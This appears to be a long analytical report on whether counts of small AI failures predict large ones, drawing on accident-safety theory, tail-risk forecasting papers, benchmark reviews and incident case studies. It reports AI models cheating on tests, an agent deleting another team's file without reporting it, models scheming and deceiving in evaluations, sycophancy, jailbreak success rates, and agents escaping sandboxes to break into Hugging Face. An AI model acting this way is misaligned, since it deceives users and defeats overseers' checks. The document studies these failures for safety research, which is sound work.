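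The trend over time also counts against using incidents as a substitute for deaths. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at major US airlines, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. Fuller reporting could explain some of the increase, but then a rising count might only mean that an airline is reporting more honestly. Barnett and Wang still wanted safety staff to study every incident, but they objected to using the totals to measure current safety.

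#### Mines

The best evidence for Heinrich's triangle comes from mining. Yorio and Moore tested it on records from more than 25,000 US mining establishments. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) reports the findings and concludes that less severe incidents at a mine can predict deaths there in a later year, though with significant caveats.

ISHN's *The safety triangle* reports that when the researchers graded injuries by working days lost, the effect weakened steadily as the injuries became less severe. That pattern disappeared when they used the mine regulator's own categories. They left it to future research to establish whether minor injuries and deaths in mines share causes.

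Shared causes could plausibly explain the link between minor injuries and deaths in mines. A falling rock or a reversing truck can bruise one miner and kill another, as can the falling object in Hale's crane example. But Hallowell and colleagues found no discernible association between recordable injury rates and deaths. The two results could both be right, because minor injuries and deaths may have less in common in the work Hallowell and colleagues studied than they do in mines. Even a strong link in mines would not show that sprained ankles predict refinery explosions.

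### No failures in 3,000 tests

AI testers often have no failures to count. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing them all would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is 3 ÷ n.

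At ten million uses a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a day, the testers would need about 30 million passes in a row.

Even the limit of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are in a language that the testers left out, and the model fails on 10 percent of them. It would then fail once in 1,000 uses, or 10,000 times a day, but the testers could run a billion tests in other languages without seeing any of these failures.

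The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 tests are 100 questions, each worded in 30 ways, and the model always treats the 30 versions alike, the testers have only 100 separate pieces of evidence. The upper limit then rises to about 3 percent, or 300,000 failures a day.

Failures in use can also share a cause. If a system is used ten million times a day and fails on average once in 1,000 uses, it could fail 10,000 times every day. Or, on one day in every 1,000, a faulty update could switch off a safety filter and make all ten million uses go wrong. Testers working on any of the other 999 days would find no failures.

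#### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question safely once and harmfully the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models, without trying to get round their safety training. They first took one answer per question, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. Then they drew 10,000 answers to each question with the usual randomness. The share of questions with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6 to 74.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo 3 7B.

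One harmful answer in 10,000 was enough for a question to count toward these percentages, so they do not mean that the models usually gave harmful answers. The method is also sensitive to mistakes by the judging program. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would cause about 63 percent of questions to be counted. Its real error rate was probably much lower, at least on Olmo's answers, because Olmo's total was only 17.9 percent. Still, testing a single answer per question misses risks that appear with repetition.

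Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an older method for estimating rare events. They altered each model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gave harmful answers more often. They drew answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1 time in 10 and the original gives it 1 time in 10,000, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but the method requires access to the model's internal workings.

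The more efficient method also let them test rewordings. They had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to make it more effective at drawing out harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the Phi-4 model would answer harmfully rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. The 30 versions of a question in the earlier example would therefore not all behave the same way. Together they would be worth between 100 and 3,000 independent tests, and finding the actual number would require measurement.

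### Forecasting the worst case from a small sample

If testers can measure how close each question comes to producing a failure, they may be able to forecast failures they haven't yet seen. Hydrologists similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models using a five-step method.

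1. For each of m test queries, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out how rare each one is. Among 1,000 queries, about 1 in 1,000 scores as high as the top one and about 1 in 100 as high as the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
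5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in real use. This gives a score of −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assumed their scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line in step 4 is nearly straight at the high end.

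A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour and the riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. A straight line in step 4 means that every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, which is a third in this example.

| Number of queries | Chance for the riskiest one | Source |
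|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

In a test with one answer per query, the developer would almost certainly have seen no failures at all.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on two older Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and on the base models they were built from. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In the main experiments they measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this probability can be calculated without drawing thousands of answers. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

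Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all settings, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The remaining forecasts must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

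A smaller experiment was closer to what a developer would want to know. The researchers repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. The forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the riskiest query would elicit that information more often than not.

This accuracy is useful for a quantity that ordinary tests would record as zero, but it depends on the test queries and the real ones coming from the same source, and on attackers not adapting to the model as they go. The forecast also rests on only ten scores, so an unusual sample can skew it. The researchers checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion real ones would have to extrapolate across six.

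#### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined the two assumptions behind the line: that the tail stays straight up to the scale of real use, and that the test set includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. To show what happens when the second fails, they built a game in which users try to trick a model into revealing a password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87 percent chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has about a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts and the forecast is too low.

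Forecasts were also too low for real user prompts that were marked as toxic but that nobody had designed to cause trouble. The researchers measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and all eleven models exceeded the forecast. These forecasts covered only about eight times as many prompts as the test sets contained, a much smaller extrapolation than Jones and colleagues had attempted.

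Angell and colleagues got better results when they used their probability estimates to predict the worst case among unseen questions. But they had randomly assigned 30 percent of their reworded questions to testing and 70 percent to stand in for real use. Each question had 25 versions, so almost every question had versions in both groups, and the "unseen" questions were mostly new wordings of questions they had already tested.

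Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They trained models so that the riskiest queries fell closer to the line, which cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game. A gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. A model trained this way could learn to score well on the measure without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer, where the score does not register it. They checked for this in a harder version of the game by drawing 8,064 longer answers from each model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of its answers, and the trained model never revealed it.

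### Failures that pass the same barriers

In the successful predictions, the small failure is evidence about a barrier that also has to stop the large one. A query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer tests the same safety training in the same model as a query with a 1 in 60 chance. Hale's falling object gets past the same fastenings whether it hits someone or not.

Swuste and colleagues describe the bowtie diagram that engineers use to show this. Hazards are on the left, and several possible accident sequences lead from them to a central event, when people lose control of the hazard. More sequences lead from there to the injuries and damage on the right. Barriers stand across each sequence. Tripping on the stairs involves none of the barriers that keep petrol inside a distillation tower, but the eight earlier releases from the stack at Texas City had passed several of them, even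 though nobody was hurt. Eight releases were too few to give a useful annual rate, but each was a reason to examine the tower.

Suppose a model's safety training fails to stop 1 in 100 disguised requests for help with a weapon, and a separate filter misses 1 in 1,000 of them. If the two fail independently, 1 request in 100,000 gets through. If every request that gets past the filter also gets past the safety training, 1 in 1,000 gets through, which is a hundred times as many. Counting the rude jokes that get past the safety training might help to estimate its failure rate on weapons requests, provided that the model refuses both kinds of request in the same way. But if the filter looks only for weapons, that count provides no evidence about how often the filter fails, or whether it fails on the same requests as the model.

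## What do AI safety evaluations measure now, and why those things?

Counting small failures can help predict large ones if both have to get past the same barriers, so it matters which failures AI testers choose to count. Yu and colleagues examined this choice in a review of 210 safety benchmarks, which they sorted by how well people already knew and understood the risks being tested.

### Mostly known risks, mostly pass or fail

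| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | offensive answers to a fixed list of prompts |
| Expected but poorly understood | 33 | new ways around a model's safety training |
| Documented in other fields but neglected in safety tests | 5 | worse performance on inputs unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | harmful behaviour that emerges when several models interact |

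The bottom row is so small partly because nobody can write a scoring rule for a failure until someone has described it. One of the two exceptions used a language model to write the test questions, and its creators found behaviour they had not anticipated. Publishing it made it a known risk, so later benchmarks for it would belong in the top row. The five benchmarks in the third row are harder to excuse, because researchers in neighbouring fields had already documented those problems.

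The review found that 166 benchmarks rely mainly on the share of answers that pass or fail, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Of those 36, 14 justify their severity scale with a source such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 use the authors' own judgement or a language model's ratings, or give no reason. In 143 benchmarks, the model answers a single message, although people often use these models in long conversations. Only 72 benchmarks come with a clear account of their blind spots.

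Yu and colleagues found the benchmarks by searching conference papers and preprints for safety-related words together with the word "benchmark". They read in batches until new papers stopped revealing new methods, at about 160 papers, then continued to 210 to make sure. This kind of search is a good way to find out which methods exist, but it does not produce a random sample, so the share of benchmarks that test known risks may differ across the whole field from the 81 percent they found.

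The coding also required judgement, because the line between "known" and "expected but poorly understood" is not sharp. Two authors tried the categories on ten benchmarks and compared their answers, and the team revised the rules. Then one author coded each benchmark, another checked the result, and they discussed any disagreements. A checker who can see the first answer may be inclined to accept it. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicating trends. An error of ten or twenty benchmarks would not change the main result, since the top row is five times the size of the next.

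The review's search would have missed most private tests at AI companies and any audit that was not called a benchmark. So although the review is strong evidence about published benchmarks, it is weak evidence about safety assessment as a whole.

### From failure rates to exposure

As a formula, the correction for exposure that Yu and colleagues suggest is:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

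They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from one benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content, so the figures here come from its appendix, where the arithmetic is correct.

| Category | Harmful requests answered | Share of real queries | Harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
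|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

On the benchmark, the model did about nine times worse on sexual content than on self-harm. In estimated use, the gap is about a thousandfold because requests for sexual content are far more common. A developer who wanted to reduce the total number of harmful answers would therefore start with sexual content. But the formula doesn't account for how much damage each answer does, and one answer that encourages a suicidal person could do more damage than a thousand explicit stories.

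The formula also depends on the benchmark's requests resembling real ones in the same category. People who write benchmarks may choose blatant requests, while many real ones are mild or ambiguous. We can also learn little about deliberate attackers from prevalence, because they look for whichever request works.

Potential harm also depends on how many people use a product. For an illustrative benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues tested how current chatbots respond in scenarios involving suicide attempts. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of a "good" standard in 12.5 percent of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. The estimate depends on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice, and on grades from a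 language model, which exactly matched an expert's on 77 percent of 30 sampled items.

#### Adding severity

In another example, Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright failures might cost a chatbot company with 1,000 daily users.

1. The users send about 3.65 million queries a year.
2. About 1 percent of these are jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. That makes 36,500.
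3. GPT-4 Turbo fails on 0.6 percent of copyright jailbreaks, which gives 219 failures.
4. About 0.2 percent of copyright complaints end in a lawsuit, which gives 0.44 lawsuits a year.
5. A typical award is $31,591, so the expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000.

Step 3 treats every jailbreak as a request for copyrighted material because the true share is unknown, which probably makes the estimate too high. Step 5 lowers the estimate because it uses $31,591, the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, although a few awards run into millions of dollars. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, their ordinary average is about $400,000, and the expected cost rises to roughly $180,000 a year, mostly from rare, very large awards. The pass-fail share is 0.6 percent in both calculations.

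### A public tally

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It is one of the largest current collections of safety scores, with 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Most public data on the safety of AI models come from their developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), so independent results are useful. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data.

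| Model | Chemical weapons: attempts that succeed | Biological weapons: attempts that succeed | Runs in which the agent cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The two weapons columns measure safeguards by giving the chance that one jailbreak attempt will get help with a weapon. That chance depends on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's public red-teaming contest in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8 percent of them succeeded. Only 1,179 participants had any success, and they averaged about 133 successes each. Most participants therefore had a success rate of zero, while the most skilled must have done much better than 2.8 percent. A company worried about a few determined attackers would learn more from the best participants' results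 than from the average.

The last column measures model behaviour by counting cases of reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing what the user wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

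Each model's score is its average cheating rate across the 25 scenarios, which can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1 percent. A model would get about that score if it cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated every time in one scenario and almost never in the others. In the second case, it would always cheat for a customer whose work resembled that one scenario.

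#### What a small cheat is supposed to reveal

Gray Swan classes reward hacking under loss of control, one of its four catastrophic risks. Deleting a file is not a catastrophe in itself, so this classification makes sense only if small cheats are evidence about large ones. The title of an article by Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states this assumption. The common reading of Heinrich's triangle similarly links minor accidents, such as sprained ankles, to disasters such as explosions. The link between small and large cheats has a better basis, because the same model would decide whether to commit each. InternetUA mentions August 2026 research in which Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

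Even so, the cheating rate measures only part of what went wrong with the shared files. Somebody had given the agent permission to delete another team's work. Removing that permission would have prevented the loss, even if the agent was still inclined to take shortcuts. But the model's score would improve only if the testers also changed the permissions in their scenarios.

The failure rate of single agents also does not predict how they behave in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of teammates cheated too, and 34 percent cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among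 agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This is a weakness in the system because it lies in how the agents share their work, but Vaid still measured it by counting the agents that cheated. Testing each agent alone would have missed most of it.

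### What a developer's report adds

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers more than Gray Swan's tracker.

| What it concerns | Gray Swan's tracker | Anthropic's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | cheating, flattery of users, manipulative design | responses to requests that touch on usage rules, users' wellbeing and bias |
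| Capability | part of the stated aim, though the main scores concern behaviour and safeguards | help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research |
| Safeguards | resistance to jailbreaks and to hidden instructions | harmless requests blocked by mistake; search for severe jailbreaks |
| Organisation | none of the nine risk areas | vetting of some customers; outside testing; a changed risk judgement |

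Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted customers get direct access to Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the next versions, which keep this arrangement. A safety score for "the model" is therefore ambiguous, because a request that fails in one product could succeed in the other.

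In the capability row, the card gives judgements as well as scores. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Test results inform these conclusions, but people still have to decide how much help is meaningful.

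Unlike the rest of the table, the organisational entries describe arrangements and decisions. They do not measure how well these work, for example how often vetting lets in someone it should have stopped. The most informative entry is that Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model "low" in this card, after previously calling it "very low". The company's stated reason was greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations came to light, not a worse benchmark score. At Texas City, by contrast, executives let a good injury rate outweigh direct warnings about the plant.

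Anthropic's next card, from November, also concentrates on the model and its safeguards, judging by the headings in a review by Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The topics include biological threats, cybersecurity, harmlessness, agent safety and the model's own welfare. One heading, "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", shows how sharply an outsider can disagree with a developer's judgement of risk.

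### Watching models in use

Some developers have moved well beyond fixed lists of questions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches. The first is fixed tests, which OpenAI uses for risks it already knows about. The second is monitoring models during training and use by its own staff, and simulating deployment. The third is adversarial auditing, a deliberate search for misbehaviour that the other methods missed. OpenAI also discusses whether test results carry over to real use, including the problem of models that recognise tests.

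Monitoring can catch failures that nobody listed in advance. It also lets a company calculate a failure rate, because the company knows how many of its agents' tasks it monitored. But that rate covers only what the model did. It doesn't measure whether people acted on the monitor's warnings, which they can ignore, as they did with alarms at Longford.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most important failures often look like ordinary work. They say these failures spread across several parts of a system, build up over time, and weaken people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. For example, a company may require a person to approve each of an AI system's recommendations but give that person too little time, evidence or authority to reject any. The approval rate would then be 100 percent, although nobody was really checking the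 recommendations. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it does not show how common this problem is, but it does explain why a test that scores one answer at a time would miss it.

### Incident reports without a denominator

Incident databases avoid one weakness of benchmarks because they record failures from real use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts on sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. A language model sorted the reports by type and severity, but nobody has verified the reported events.

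| Harm | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None of any consequence | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor, recoverable | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Costly to recover from | 618 | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical | 121 | 3.4% |
| Not rated | 27 | 0.7% |

These percentages are shares of reports, and they cannot be turned into failure rates without more information:

number of reports = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

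Only the number of reports is known. The 3,607 reports represent about 36,000 failures if users report one failure in ten, or about 3.6 million if they report one in a thousand. Even if the number of failures were known, the risk per use would depend on how many tasks people gave to agents in that period.

Trends in reports are just as hard to interpret. Suppose that reports double in a year while the use of agents quadruples. If people still report the same share of failures, agents now fail half as often per task. If people have grown used to small failures and now report only half the share they used to, the failure rate has not changed. The rise in reported incidents at US airlines was ambiguous in the same way.

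Reporting habits also affect the mix of severities. If users are ten times as likely to post about an irreversible loss as about any other failure, such losses make up about 0.35 percent of failures, not the reported 3.4 percent. Irreversible losses could also be underreported, because a company that loses a customer database may prefer not to discuss it in public. Because the reports depend on what people choose to post, the 6 percent that involve reward hacking are not comparable with the cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker.

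Incident reports are more useful when read individually than when counted. The 1,468 reports of failures with no real damage may include precursors to serious ones, such as an agent that deleted the wrong folder on a machine that happened to have a backup. A developer could investigate that case without knowing how often it happens. Calculating how often it happens would require the missing usage figures, which only developers can supply for their own products.

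### Why counts prevail

Counts are easy to produce once someone has written the test. A program can put thousands of prompts to a new model on the day of its release and score the answers without human help. An outside group such as Gray Swan needs only ordinary access to the model, so it could compare 54 models on resistance to chemical weapons requests. To compare how companies decided to release those models, it would need to interview staff and read internal documents, and every company would have to agree.

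Counts also suit the people who use them. A customer choosing between two models can easily compare 0.8 percent with 8.0 percent, and a researcher can publish a table of scores. AI researchers used leaderboards, which reward the best score, long before anyone applied them to safety. Yu and colleagues see a parallel in research on algorithmic fairness, where measures succeeded because they met the needs of scholars, businesses, campaigners and journalists at once, but also narrowed the discussion to technical terms.

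Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that evaluation scores help the company decide whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards it gets and what the next round of safety training should focus on. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. A weakness that no test covers is less likely to influence these decisions. This makes the diversion claim plausible for AI, though it is not evidence that any particular piece of safety work was passed over.

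#### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value once people use it as a target. This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, and every version answers 5 percent of harmful requests. The developer tests each version on 100 newly drawn requests and releases the one with the best result. Each version has about a 3.7 percent chance of answering no more than one of its 100 requests. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.963²⁰, or about 53 percent, so more often than not the developer could report a failure rate of 1 percent or less for a model whose true rate is 5 percent. The developer could correct this error by testing the chosen version on new requests, but not by repeatedly selecting versions on the same benchmark.

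Models can also raise their scores by cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers in the test's own files. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 percent of passes, whereas one earlier audit of the same benchmark had found it in 0.3 percent of logs and another in 3.4 percent of successful runs.

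Cheating on a capability evaluation makes the score harder to interpret, even though it seems to err on the side of caution by making the model look more dangerous than it is. A model that can't complete an attack but can get into the test's own files has shown a different ability from the one the test was designed to measure.

The 2024 study *Safetywashing*, which Yu and colleagues cite, compared results across dozens of models and found that many safety scores rose with general capability. A more capable model may do better on a truthfulness test simply because it knows more facts. A developer could then present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

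This objection applies less to capability evaluations, because a higher score on them is a warning. Mythos 5.1 did better than an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, on almost all the cyberattack tests in the system card, and Anthropic responded by making Fable's filters more cautious. To find out whether cheating rates and resistance to jailbreaks mostly follow general capability, someone would have to repeat the 2024 comparison with current scores.

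#### In defence of counting

One strength of counts is that other people can check and correct them. Kouremetis could show that earlier estimates of cheating were too low because anyone can rerun the same tasks and inspect the records. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities to cheat into a set of programming tasks, so a program can record each cheat automatically. This avoids relying on human inspectors or language models as judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni also released the tasks and the agents' records. Nobody can rerun a company's judgement that a risk is "low", so a reader who disagrees, as Mowshowitz did, can only argue against it.

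Counts also let evaluators check whether a repair worked. When Kouremetis added instructions not to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent under the strictest wording. But the same records showed that eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, that four cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts, and that the method of cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. In its September card, Anthropic reports adjusting Fable's safeguards so that they blocked fewer harmless requests than the previous version had at launch. The company needed a count of those mistakes to know that the adjustment helped.

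These are good reasons to keep counting model failures, but they apply to faults that a developer can fix by changing a model, a prompt or a filter. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It argues that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt good practices, including in organisational risk management.

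Their research priorities include clear processes inside organisations for escalating concerns and reporting incidents. They also treat "system safety assessment" as a separate topic from the evaluation of AI systems, but the chapter on risk assessment gives it less than one page, compared with about three for evaluations.

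## What caused recent AI incidents, and would the tests have shown it?

In a few cases, companies have published enough to check the Singapore Consensus's claim about preventable incidents. We can ask what tests had found beforehand, what failed, who had noticed, and whether an existing test could have caught the problem.

### ChatGPT starts to flatter

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model tended to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse, a pattern OpenAI calls sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

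OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. Results generally looked good both in automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI examined their ratings and habits. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems.

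Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether that feeling alone was reason to hold back the update. It went ahead because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and later said this was "the wrong call". This is good evidence for the misreading claim. OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than a warning, as BP's refining executives did when they looked at Texas City's injury rates. But the warning at OpenAI was much vaguer than the ones at Texas City. Some of the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

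The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them was training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this problem because it also relied partly on users' ratings. If users enjoy flattery, their ratings train the model to flatter them and then raise the flattering model's results in the test.

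OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since researchers had published several tests by 2023. Some check whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. These might well have detected the change, but a model can keep to correct answers and still encourage a user's anger. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement even when the metrics look good, which could help with problems that nobody has thought to test for.

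### Grok's changed instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok's answers depend partly on its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes. On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said in a statement the next day that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. This person had got round the company's review process for such changes. xAI promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and said it would publish Grok's prompts.

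Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to software that sits between X and the model. For 16 hours, outdated code had given Grok instructions to, among other things, match the tone of the posts it was answering. When those posts were extremist, Grok's replies often were too. xAI did not describe this change as unauthorised, so the stricter review it had promised in May either did not cover this code or let the change through.

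Neither statement mentions test results or staff warnings from before the changes. Earlier tests of the model would have been little help, because xAI had since changed the model's instructions. The company said the July problem was independent of the underlying language model. The change was made outside the model, but a model with better safety training might have refused to praise Hitler whatever the tone of the conversation.

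A simple test could probably have caught the July problem. To find the cause, xAI tested which instructions produced the bad replies, and it could have tested the new instructions the same way before using them in public. Suppose the new instructions made 2 percent of replies offensive. If xAI had tested them on 200 recent posts, the chance of seeing no offensive replies would have been 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent.

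The same test might not have helped in May, because whoever bypassed the review would presumably have bypassed any test that was part of it. To spot that weakness, xAI would have needed to know how many changes were reaching users without review. Those changes can be counted too, but the count describes the company's procedures, so testing Grok's answers would not reveal it.

### A missing dataset at Anthropic

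Testing sometimes catches an organisation's mistakes in time. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version. Apollo's scenarios gave the model a goal that was easier to pursue by deceiving people. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even for use inside Anthropic.

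Anthropic's system card for the model describes a broader fault in early versions, which were too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. Staff found that they had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. Anthropic trained the model further and reported that it had largely fixed the fault before release.

The tests counted what the model did, but part of the cause was a mistake people made in assembling the training data. A test of a component can therefore expose a weakness in the process that produced it. These tests did so because the missing examples changed the model's behaviour in situations that testers had already thought to try. If Anthropic had left out examples on a subject that no test covered, it might never have noticed. Besides counting, Anthropic's staff studied the early versions in open-ended conversations and had to trace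 the behaviour to its cause.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full abilities. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, which were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

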